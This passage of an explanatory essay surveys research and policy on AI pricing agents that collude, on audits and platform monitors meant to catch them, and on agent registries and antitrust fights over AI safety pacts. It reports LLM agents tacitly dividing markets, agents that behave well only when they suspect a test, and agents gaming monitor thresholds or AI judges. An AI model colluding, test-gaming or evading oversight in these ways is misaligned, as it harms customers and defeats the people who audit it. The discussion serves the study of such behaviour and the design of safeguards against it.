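Pricing agents could make collusion harder to detect. Many human cartels come to light because one member confesses in exchange for immunity. But immunity, like the CMA's rewards for informants, does little when nobody has noticed the collusion. If the agents keep prices high without any agreement, customers generally have no case, so *p* is close to zero and tripling the damages hardly helps. An owner also can't weigh the gain from a cartel against the penalty if she doesn't know that her agent has joined one, though the risk of a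 penalty may persuade her to supervise the agent.

### Auditing a pricing agent

Detection could also become easier, because software often leaves logs and investigators can run it again. Fish and colleagues reran GPT-4 with small changes to its notes, a test that investigators can't run on a phone call between two managers. Harrington's proposed ban on certain pricing algorithms relies on the same advantage.

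*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit of a seller's pricing program that doesn't need the program's code. The auditor uses the data the program collected. For each price the program charged, the auditor estimates how much more the seller would have earned in those periods by charging a different price, with its rivals' prices unchanged. The estimated gain is almost zero if the program competes well, but large if it keeps to a high price, because undercutting rivals would have earned the seller more in the short run.

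If both sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market charge 1.78, either could earn about 10% more in that period by cutting its own price to about 1.61. If both charge 1.69, the average price of the GPT-4 agents with the undercutting prompt, the best price cut would earn about 5% more. If both charge the competitive price of 1.47, neither could earn more by changing its price.

The audit would also catch a seller that a ban on threats would miss. In the proof by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, the seller that draws its prices at random earns about 0.37 per period. It would fail the audit because it would have earned nearly 1 by always slightly undercutting its rival's learning program.

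Sellers could try to pass the audit by overstating their costs. A price of 1.78 would be competitive in this market if each product cost about 1.35 to make, instead of 1. In a 2025 follow-up, Hartline and colleagues acknowledged this loophole and suggested checking whether the claimed costs are reasonable for the industry. The auditor also needs to know what customers would have bought at other prices, which is difficult if the program never tried them. The original audit required programs to try every price occasionally, but the follow-up relaxed that requirement.

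Rerunning a pricing agent in a laboratory has a different weakness, because the agent would pass even if it behaved well only when it suspected a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced their emissions when their software recognised an official test, and Claude Fable 5.2 treated simulated customers' complaints as exam questions. An audit of real sales avoids this problem because it uses prices that customers have already paid.

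Enforcers already use simpler tools to look for human cartels. Switzerland's competition authority opened a case against road builders in 2013 after a statistical screen of their bids, and penalised them for bid rigging in 2016. Martin Huber and David Imhof (2019) added machine learning to such screens and correctly classified about 84% of Swiss construction tenders as collusive or competitive. Spain's competition authority has built a machine-learning tool to screen bids on public contracts.

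These tools work better for choosing whom to investigate than for proving guilt. Suppose bidders rigged 50 of 1,000 tenders, and a tool judges both rigged and honest tenders correctly 84% of the time. It would flag 42 rigged tenders and 152 honest ones. Investigators would have 194 files to read instead of 1,000, but nearly four in five of those would concern honest bidders.

Even a perfect audit would not help customers if the law allowed the conduct it revealed, though the audit could make a new law easier to pass. Critch argued in his survey that companies find it harder to dismiss a demand as impossible once researchers have shown how to meet it.

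### Expertise and capture

An authority needs skilled staff to run such audits, and the companies it supervises usually know more about their own systems than it does. It can rely on outside auditors instead. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor to check them, and a committee of each company's board to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would oversee it.

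Auditors may be lenient if the company they audit pays them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment suggests that a regulator with few experts can still get honest reports if it controls who chooses and pays the auditor. But an auditor who examines only one company's controls would miss harm that arises between several companies' agents.

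Capture is when an industry comes to control the authority meant to regulate it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule that costs every developer €10 million a year hardly affects a company with revenue of €10 billion, but could keep a start-up out of the market. Such a rule could also make correlated behaviour among AI agents worse, because if only two or three companies could afford a licence to sell pricing agents, more competing shops would use the same model.

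Political control is a related risk. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*, a Supreme Court decision has made the FTC as dependent on the White House as the Justice Department is. A president could therefore press the agency to spare friendly companies. Signing the accord does not seem to have protected the AI companies in this way. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that an FTC investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic emerged the day after the signing.

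With Christiano's approach, a small agency could use AI to examine code and data that its staff would never have time to read. But the agency might have to buy its AI from the companies it supervises. It could use freely downloadable models instead, but if these were weaker, they might miss what a stronger model had hidden.

### When AI companies agree to slow down

The fear of capture also shaped a dispute over whether AI companies may cooperate on safety. The dispute concerns agreements between companies run by people rather than collusion among AI agents, but it shows that a law against collusion can also restrict cooperation meant to reduce harm.

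On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow development together. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California, hoping to represent paying subscribers across the United States. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* quotes the phrase the companies allegedly used for the plan.

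The plaintiffs argue that slower progress gives subscribers less for their money. They accept that any company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption from competition law. They object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down.

The companies face a version of the prisoner's dilemma. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to the others, while much of the benefit of safer AI goes to people outside the company. The lawsuit cites a statement from July in which senior employees of several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". An agreement to slow down together would remove that pressure, but competition law makes it risky.

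The plaintiffs still have to prove that there was an agreement. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that their complaint relies on the companies' public statements. These are easy to find, but a company can publicly praise a proposal without committing to it. The companies could argue that nobody promised to delay a particular model or limit training by a particular amount.

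If the plaintiffs do prove an agreement, a concern for safety may not excuse it. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. Courts have good reason to be sceptical. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. That agreement slowed technical progress and left the public with dirtier air.

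The European Commission has also approved an agreement that reduced an externality. In 1999 it allowed washing machine makers to agree to stop selling their least efficient models, after estimating that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost to buyers. The manufacturers had agreed on a clear standard that outsiders could check. An agreement to slow AI development would be harder to approve on the same grounds, because nobody can reliably estimate the harm it would prevent.

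Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption to start work. The government's response was mostly hostile. In *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Godoy (2026) quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an exemption. Speaking for himself, Ferguson said that they were asking for barriers against new competitors. Huamani reports that Trump rejected calls for regulation and that Senator Josh Hawley ruled out supporting an exemption.

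Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which is more than Amodei publicly asked for. Some senators had been more sympathetic, and earlier in the year they had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold 2026, *Exclusive: Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

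Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse" but propose a way to structure safety talks. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan, although its answer doesn't prevent customers from suing. Under a separate law, joint research ventures that notify the government risk paying only their customers' actual losses instead of triple that amount. But that law protects joint research, so an agreement to do less research would fit poorly under it.

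Even sharing information about dangers may carry some legal risk. ProMarket, a website about competition policy, warns that an alliance of AI companies that shares sensitive information to protect the internet could violate the Sherman Act. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether existing law could handle safety cooperation or whether such cooperation needed special protection.

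Competition law could also discourage useful cooperation between agents. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, the agents could have avoided making 2.4 million requests by agreeing to take turns. If they had worked for competing firms, however, that agreement would have limited how much each firm used the service. A court might accept this because it would waste less capacity. But a cautious company might forbid its agents to talk to competitors' agents at all, which would prevent some cartels but also many useful agreements.

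### Harm that crosses borders

A shop in Lyon could use an agent made in California and running on a server in Singapore to undercut a rival in Madrid. Competition authorities can already handle many cross-border cases, because they generally claim jurisdiction over foreign cartels that harm customers at home. The EU, for example, fined AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy that helped chemical producers run their cartels. Fines work if the company has money or customers within the authority's reach, but they are much less useful against an unknown person running a downloaded model abroad.

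Harm spread across many countries is harder to deal with, because each government may care mainly about its own share. Suppose a company's agents earn €40 million for its home country and cause €100 million of harm, split equally between that country and three others. The home country has a net gain of €15 million, so its government has a reason to allow the agents, even though the four countries together lose €60 million. If one government imposes strict rules, companies may move to another country, as they do in Critch's production-web story.

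Treaties can change these incentives. The 1987 Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with countries that did not join, which made staying out expensive. But inspectors can identify a banned chemical more easily than they can tell what an AI agent is doing on a private server. Competition between governments also makes agreement harder. Huamani reports that the Trump administration wants American developers to stay ahead of Chinese ones. A slowdown agreed by four American companies would not bind developers in China.

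### Institutions that need people

All these objections assume that institutions try to protect the public but might fail. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions might stop serving people at all. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. People who are treated badly can withhold their work, money or cooperation.

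If AI systems did most of this work, institutions could continue to function while giving people less attention. This could happen without any AI system seizing power, because each company or ministry could replace its staff for ordinary reasons such as cost and quality, and competition would push others to follow. Kulveit and colleagues add that the changes would reinforce one another. For example, companies that earned more from automation could spend more on lobbying, and governments might then do less to protect the workers those companies had replaced.

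In the rich countries of the OECD, personal income taxes and social security contributions provide about half of all tax revenue. A government that got most of its money from a few AI companies would depend less on its citizens' work. Some countries that rely on oil revenue are a rough comparison, but the evidence on whether oil weakens democracy is mixed. Michael Ross (2001) found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to cause authoritarian rule. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and it kept them.

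Law enforcement also depends on people. Employees report crimes, witnesses testify, and officials sometimes refuse illegal orders. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt expects AI agents to take over more of these roles. He describes agents that are subject to the law in practice, use contracts and courts for their own purposes, and eventually help write, interpret and enforce the law. This would challenge theories that law is legitimate because humans make it. It would also make O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal to align agents with the law harder to carry out, because the agents would help decide what the law says.

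One reply is that people's political rights don't depend on how useful they are. Pensioners mostly don't work, yet politicians in many democracies compete hard for their votes. Loyal AI agents could also help citizens read budgets, challenge official decisions and organise with others, as Christiano's argument would suggest. But pensioners live in countries whose governments still need other citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and rights might be harder to defend if a government needed hardly anyone.

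Kulveit and colleagues' full argument requires AI that can replace most workers, soldiers and officials. Today's agents can't do that, and experiments on price-fixing or crowded job queues don't show whether future ones will. The argument is still relevant to how government agencies adopt AI now. An agency that lets an AI system close cases may work faster, but it will have fewer employees who could object if a minister told the agency to leave a favoured company alone.

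## Can rules be built into the places where agents meet?

A marketplace can hide or suspend a seller that keeps prices high, if its contract with sellers allows it. Unlike a court, it doesn't need proof that the seller agreed on anything with a rival. It can also see every offer as it is made. Several groups of researchers therefore want to build rules, monitoring and penalties into the platforms where agents interact.

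Researchers who propose such rules mostly see them as a supplement to other safeguards. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that training is not enough, because agents that behave well alone can still drift into collusion together. They want to change the agents' surroundings so that good behaviour is their best option. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) treat legal liability and regulation as an outer layer around the marketplace. But the platform's rules might be the only ones that apply where the law leaves a gap, as it does with tacit collusion.

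### Fining sellers who divide a market

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*. They used a Cournot market, in which sellers choose how much to produce and the price depends on their total output.

The set-up comes from a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues. Firm 1 can make product A for $40 and product B for $50, and firm 2 has the opposite costs. Each product's price is $100 minus 50 cents for every unit of it for sale. If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. Both products then cost about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 per round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, it makes 60 units, the price rises to $70, and its profit rises to $1,800. Splitting the products this way is called market division, a form of collusion. The arrangement is fragile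 because either firm could earn another $200 by making 20 units of its rival's product.

The researchers told language-model agents to maximise their firm's long-run profit. The agents could see past prices and quantities and keep notes, but they could not message each other. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played against a copy of themselves and against each other, which made six pairings. Each pairing played 15 times under each of three conditions:

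| | No governance | Written rules only | Rules, monitoring and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Runs** | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| **Severe collusion** | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| **Strong or severe collusion** | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| **Average collusion score (0 to 4)** | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The score depends on how much each firm specialises and how far one firm dominates each product, compared with the competitive equilibrium. The complete division in the example would count as severe.

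The written rules banned collusion, market division and restricting output, and warned the agents that someone might be monitoring them. The rules made little difference: severe collusion occurred in 40 runs with them and 45 without them, which could easily be chance, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the rules. With monitoring and sanctions, severe collusion occurred in only five runs, and the average score fell for all six pairings.

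*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a smaller test, which repeated Fish and colleagues' pricing experiment using a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Deducting expected damages from the sellers' profits brought prices close to that level. Adding another seller that set prices at random worked best, which suggests that a platform might lower prices more by making entry easy than by punishing sellers. The sellers in this test colluded less than the GPT-4 sellers to begin with, so they may also have been easier to correct.

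### How the governance graph works

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call their system of rules a "governance graph", because it consists of a set of statuses and the permitted moves between them. It works as follows:

1. Before the first round, the system publishes a file that lists the statuses, the moves and the penalties. A firm starts as active and can move to warning, fined and suspended.
2. Each round, a program called the Oracle checks the market for four signals: firms changing output in the same direction at once, firms' outputs staying unusually similar, one firm dominating a product, and firms specialising. It uses fixed thresholds and no language model.
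3. If the signals cross the thresholds, the Oracle opens a case, and the published rules determine which move to request.
4. A second program, the Controller, checks that the file permits the move. It then applies the penalty and adds the evidence to a permanent log.
5. Each firm receives a notice with its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to recover.

Fines start at 35% of the round's profit and rise to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm produces nothing for several rounds. A firm that returns to competitive behaviour can earn credits that reduce its fines, so it has a reason to stop colluding even after a penalty.

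As with damages for cartels, the fines deter collusion only if the expected penalty is at least as large as the extra profit. In the example, colluding earns an extra $356 per round. The lowest fine, 35% of $1,800, is $630, which is enough if a colluding firm expects to pay it at least 56% of the time. A 100% fine is enough if the firm expects to pay it at least 20% of the time. A program that checks every round might well catch collusion that often.

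The threat of penalties alone did not stop the agents from colluding. The system took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The experiment had no sellers known to be competing, so it can't show how often the system would fine a firm that was not colluding. The notices also told firms to diversify, so some of the improvement may have come from repeated advice rather than from fines.

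A more serious problem is that the Oracle monitors the same things the researchers used to measure success. Suppose each firm in the example made 35 units of its cheaper product and 25 of the other. The price would still be $70 and each firm would earn $1,550, more than under competition. But the firms would be less specialised than firms that were competing, and their market shares would be more equal, so the collusion score would be zero. The Oracle's check for similar outputs might catch them, depending on its threshold. Sellers' profits fell by 16% under the sanctions, but the fines themselves may account for part of that. The experiment is therefore good evidence that sanctions change what agents do, but weaker evidence that customers pay less.

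Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds and that their two-firm market leaves out features such as contracts, new competitors and private information. They also chose the penalties after trial runs in the same market. A real platform would have to set penalties without knowing the competitive outcome so precisely.

### Showing customers the cheaper seller

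A platform can also discourage collusion without accusing anyone. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) studies rules that decide which sellers customers see. Under the simpler rule, the platform shows only the cheapest sellers. This lowers prices but gives customers less choice, and if the sellers keep colluding, customers should in theory end up worse off.

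The second rule also takes past prices into account. The cheapest seller becomes the only one that customers see, and keeps that position as long as it doesn't raise its price and no rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. Suppose two colluding sellers earn €50 a day each. If one cuts its price by a cent, it wins all the customers and earns almost €100. Normally its rival could punish it by undercutting, but now the rival must beat its price by more than the margin. If the margin is large enough, the first seller can drop to a price that no rival can beat by that much and still earn €50 a day. Cutting the price is then profitable however patient the sellers are, so the collusion breaks down.

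Johnson and colleagues tested both rules on learning programs like those of Calvano and colleagues. When the two products were quite different, showing every customer only one seller cut prices by 7% but left customers about 7% worse off overall, because they lost variety. When the products were more alike, the same rule cut prices by 8% and left customers 35% better off. The second rule lowered prices much further and sometimes left customers more than 75% better off. The published version (Johnson and colleagues, 2023) also concludes that a platform may have to consider past behaviour and treat sellers unequally to get these gains. That could be a problem in practice, since the margin also protects the current winner from a newcomer that is only slightly cheaper.

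A platform might be able to use a program to find such rules instead of designing them by hand. In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (2022), a learning program found display rules that worked better than the simple rule above, even without access to the sellers' private information. All these tests used simple pricing programs, and language models might respond differently.

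### Rules for a whole economy of agents

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind worry about a larger danger than high prices. They think artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a network of specialised agents rather than one system. Testing the agents individually would then miss what they can do as a group.

One proposal has four layers of defence: the marketplace's own rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, constant monitoring, and outside regulation. Some of the market rules address externalities. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicates slows down searches for everyone, so it would pay a fee that rises with the amount of duplication. Agents doing risky work would deposit money and lose it if an independent overseer found they had acted maliciously or carelessly. Small taxes on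 each interaction would discourage floods of requests, and circuit breakers would pause agents during a crisis.

Tomašev and colleagues also want to separate the agents' marketplace from the open internet and the ordinary financial system, with controlled points of contact. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) points out that a completely sealed market would be useless, since agents are valuable only if they can affect the outside world. But a crisis could spread through each point of contact. The proposal has not been tested as a whole, and Tomašev and colleagues say little about how much all these checks would cost.

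Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, is less concerned with market machinery and more with how a group of agents reaches reliable decisions and who has authority over it. He derives seven principles from research on human institutions and illustrates them with a scientific journal run for AI researchers:

- **Shared work:** agents that submit papers must also review them.
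- **Accountable authority:** editors record their reasons, and authors can appeal to someone independent.
- **Separate functions:** one decision covers whether a finding is sound, and another how much attention it deserves.
- **Independent views:** reviewers come from different operators and, if possible, different model families.
- **Criticism and correction:** the journal rewards agents for replicating results and finding errors.
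- **Human direction:** people set the goals and acceptable risks, and agents choose the methods.
- **Adaptation:** people test the rules and revise them.

The fourth principle directly addresses correlated behaviour. Törnberg warns that each rule can backfire. For instance, agents might write superficial reviews to earn the right to publish, or approve each other's papers. He proposes comparing similar groups of agents under different rules. He runs MoltJournal, a non-profit journal that applies five of the principles, so he has a stake in the idea. He does not yet report any results from the journal.

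### Identifying agents and their owners

Fines and suspensions work only if an agent can't return under a new name. The Cournot experiment had two firms, and neither could leave. On the internet, an owner could delete a suspended agent and immediately start a copy. Törnberg, like Tomašev's group, therefore wants to hold the owner accountable as well as the agent.

In *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents* (2024), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compared agents to companies, which must register a name, an address and someone who can be sued. She proposed requiring agents that trade online to register too, and requiring anyone who deals with one to check its registration. Around the same time, Alan Chan, Noam Kolt and colleagues proposed identifiers that would also record an agent's past interactions, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Agents*. Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup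 Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* compares such identifiers to the tracking signals that show a ship's location, owner and past routes.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) give a more detailed design, which came out of a workshop of 25 experts that August. An owner would register an agent with a third-party registry and receive an identifier that works like a car's licence plate. It would mean little to a stranger, but the registry could trace it to a person or company. The registry would also hold a profile of the agent, which would list:

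- the AI models it uses and the tests they have been through
- the company that provides it
- the person or company it acts for
- what it has permission to do, and who gave that permission.

A shop might ignore an agent's identifier for a small purchase, check that one exists for a larger purchase, and ask for proof of permission before accepting a large transfer. The scheme would also have to track agents that split, copy themselves or merge, including some that exist for only 20 milliseconds.

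Unlike Hadfield's earlier proposal, this one could start without new laws, because companies could adopt it voluntarily. In September 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* also called for standard identifiers and registries of models. The memo, which draws on a workshop with the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, recommends testing agents together, monitoring them continuously, reporting incidents, and using insurance and liability to reward good behaviour. It is still unsettled which organisations are best placed to do each of these tasks, and the question is on the agenda of a follow-up seminar, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet*.

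Identifiers would close one clear gap in the law by letting a victim find the owner she needs to sue. If agents crashed her website, she could give their identifiers to the registry and learn who owned them. But knowing the owners' names would not make it easier to prove that they were careless or that their agents caused the crash. Hadfield herself predicted in 2024 that courts would struggle to hold owners responsible for behaviour that nobody could have foreseen.

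For that reason, Hadfield suggested that the law might eventually have to make agents themselves liable, with their own assets to pay damages. Argentina's Congress is considering a bill that would allow companies run entirely by agents, and legislators in Delaware have seen a similar proposal. But Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu warn that owners could use such companies to escape liability. The judgment-proof problem would also remain unless the law required agents to hold enough money or insurance.

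### Would a platform want lower prices?

A platform has little reason to stop its sellers from colluding if it profits from high prices, and whether it does depends on how it charges them. In Calvano and colleagues' market, customers buy about 29% more at the competitive price of 1.47 than at the monopoly price of 1.93, so a platform that earns a fixed fee per sale would want low prices. A platform that takes a percentage of sales revenue would earn most at a price of about 1.73, more than halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price. This ignores how fees affect sellers' costs, but it suggests that a platform that charges a percentage might stop only the worst collusion.

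Sellers on many platforms bid for prominent advertising positions, and programs that learn to collude may bid less as well as charge more. According to *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), the savings on advertising can lead to lower prices, so some tacit collusion may help customers. The platform loses advertising revenue but can gain from higher demand. It might raise its commission, which would offset part of the benefit to customers.

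Some platforms might make things worse. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a platform, six sellers and a shopping agent that, like real ones, tends to choose products near the top of a list. The platform learned how much to favour sellers who paid for a high position, and the sellers learned to write descriptions that exploited the agent's biases. The table shows how much shoppers' gains changed compared with a market where the platform ranked by quality and sellers did not manipulate:

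| Who learned | Change in shoppers' gains |
|---|---|
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Platform and sellers | −37.1% |

Manipulation by sellers did no harm when the platform ranked by quality, because better sellers could write better descriptions. In a further test, manipulation hurt shoppers only when the platform ranked purely by payment. The platform and the sellers never communicated, so there might be no agreement to punish under competition law.

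Affonso's shopping agent was a formula rather than a language model, and removing its biases eliminated the harm. Less biased shopping agents would therefore help. A rule that stops platforms from ignoring quality would also help, but someone other than the platform would have to enforce it.

Proponents have two answers to the problem of incentives. Johnson and colleagues note that steering customers to cheaper sellers can raise a platform's own profit, so some platforms may do it voluntarily. Tomašev and colleagues instead want several independent bodies with the power to investigate a marketplace and intervene. The first answer seems right for platforms that compete hard for customers. A dominant platform can disappoint its customers without losing many of them, so it would probably need outside supervision.

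### Who writes the rules, and who checks the monitor?

In the Cournot experiment, the researchers wrote the rules, ran the market and enforced the penalties. Few sellers would accept a platform with all three powers if it also sold its own products there. Törnberg wants humans to keep authority over goals and acceptable risks, and to be accountable to the people affected. He adds that experiments can measure whether agents follow a goal but can't show whether the goal is legitimate. Legitimacy remains a political question, as it is for ordinary law.

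The designs differ on how much agents should know about the rules. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues publish everything, so that a firm can check why it was fined and an outsider can compare one version of the rules with the next. Tomašev and colleagues want to hide the exact triggers, because agents would otherwise stay just below them. Both concerns are reasonable, and a platform could borrow from tax authorities, which publish the tax rules but not how they choose whom to audit. A penalized seller would still need to see the evidence against it to be able to appeal.

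A permanent log helps outsiders check the monitor because they can rerun its decisions, but it does not show whether the rules were fair or whether the monitor overlooked something. Openness can also make collusion easier, because sellers who can see their rivals' sales in detail can spot a secret price cut and punish it. A platform that collects sellers' private data and uses it to advise them on prices could face the same kind of lawsuit as RealPage.

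Tomašev and colleagues propose using an AI judge when a fixed program can't tell whether an agent did good work. They say independent bodies should supply these judges and test them strictly, because agents will try to manipulate them. They also admit that whoever controls the central infrastructure could switch off the safeguards or turn them against others, and leave the solution to further work. Dividing the powers to write rules, enforce them and hear appeals would reduce this danger, but it would also slow decisions.

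### Can agents go elsewhere?

In the Cournot example, colluding firms earn about 25% more than competing ones, so they have good reason to prefer a marketplace without an Oracle. But if buyers stay where prices are low, a seller that leaves loses its sales. This gives a strict marketplace power over collusion, but less over externalities, since the people harmed may not be customers. A marketplace that makes agents pay for congestion they cause elsewhere could lose both buyers and sellers to one that doesn't.

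Tomašev and colleagues would deal with this through international agreements that leave no safe havens. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu rely more on controlling things agents need, such as bank accounts and rented computing power. They concede that strict limits on payments could push agents towards cryptocurrencies, whose payments are hard to reverse and often anonymous. They suggest that developers train agents to refuse unregulated currencies unless a human has approved their use. Users could retrain downloaded models to remove this restriction, but shops and banks that insisted on an identifier could still turn those agents away.

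### Privacy

A registry that can trace every agent could also reveal what each agent's owner buys, reads and asks about. Under Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu's design, a shop would normally see only a pseudonym. A neutral third party would hold the sensitive information and release it only through a legal process after an agent had caused harm. They also want registries to collect as little information as possible, and they worry that people will increasingly have to prove they are not AI agents.

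These protections are much better than a public list of owners, but they depend on the registry. Hackers could steal its records, and a government could weaken the legal process or ignore it. Using several registries would limit the damage from any one leak, but it would also make it harder to notice that a thousand apparently separate agents, each sending a modest number of requests, belong to the same person.
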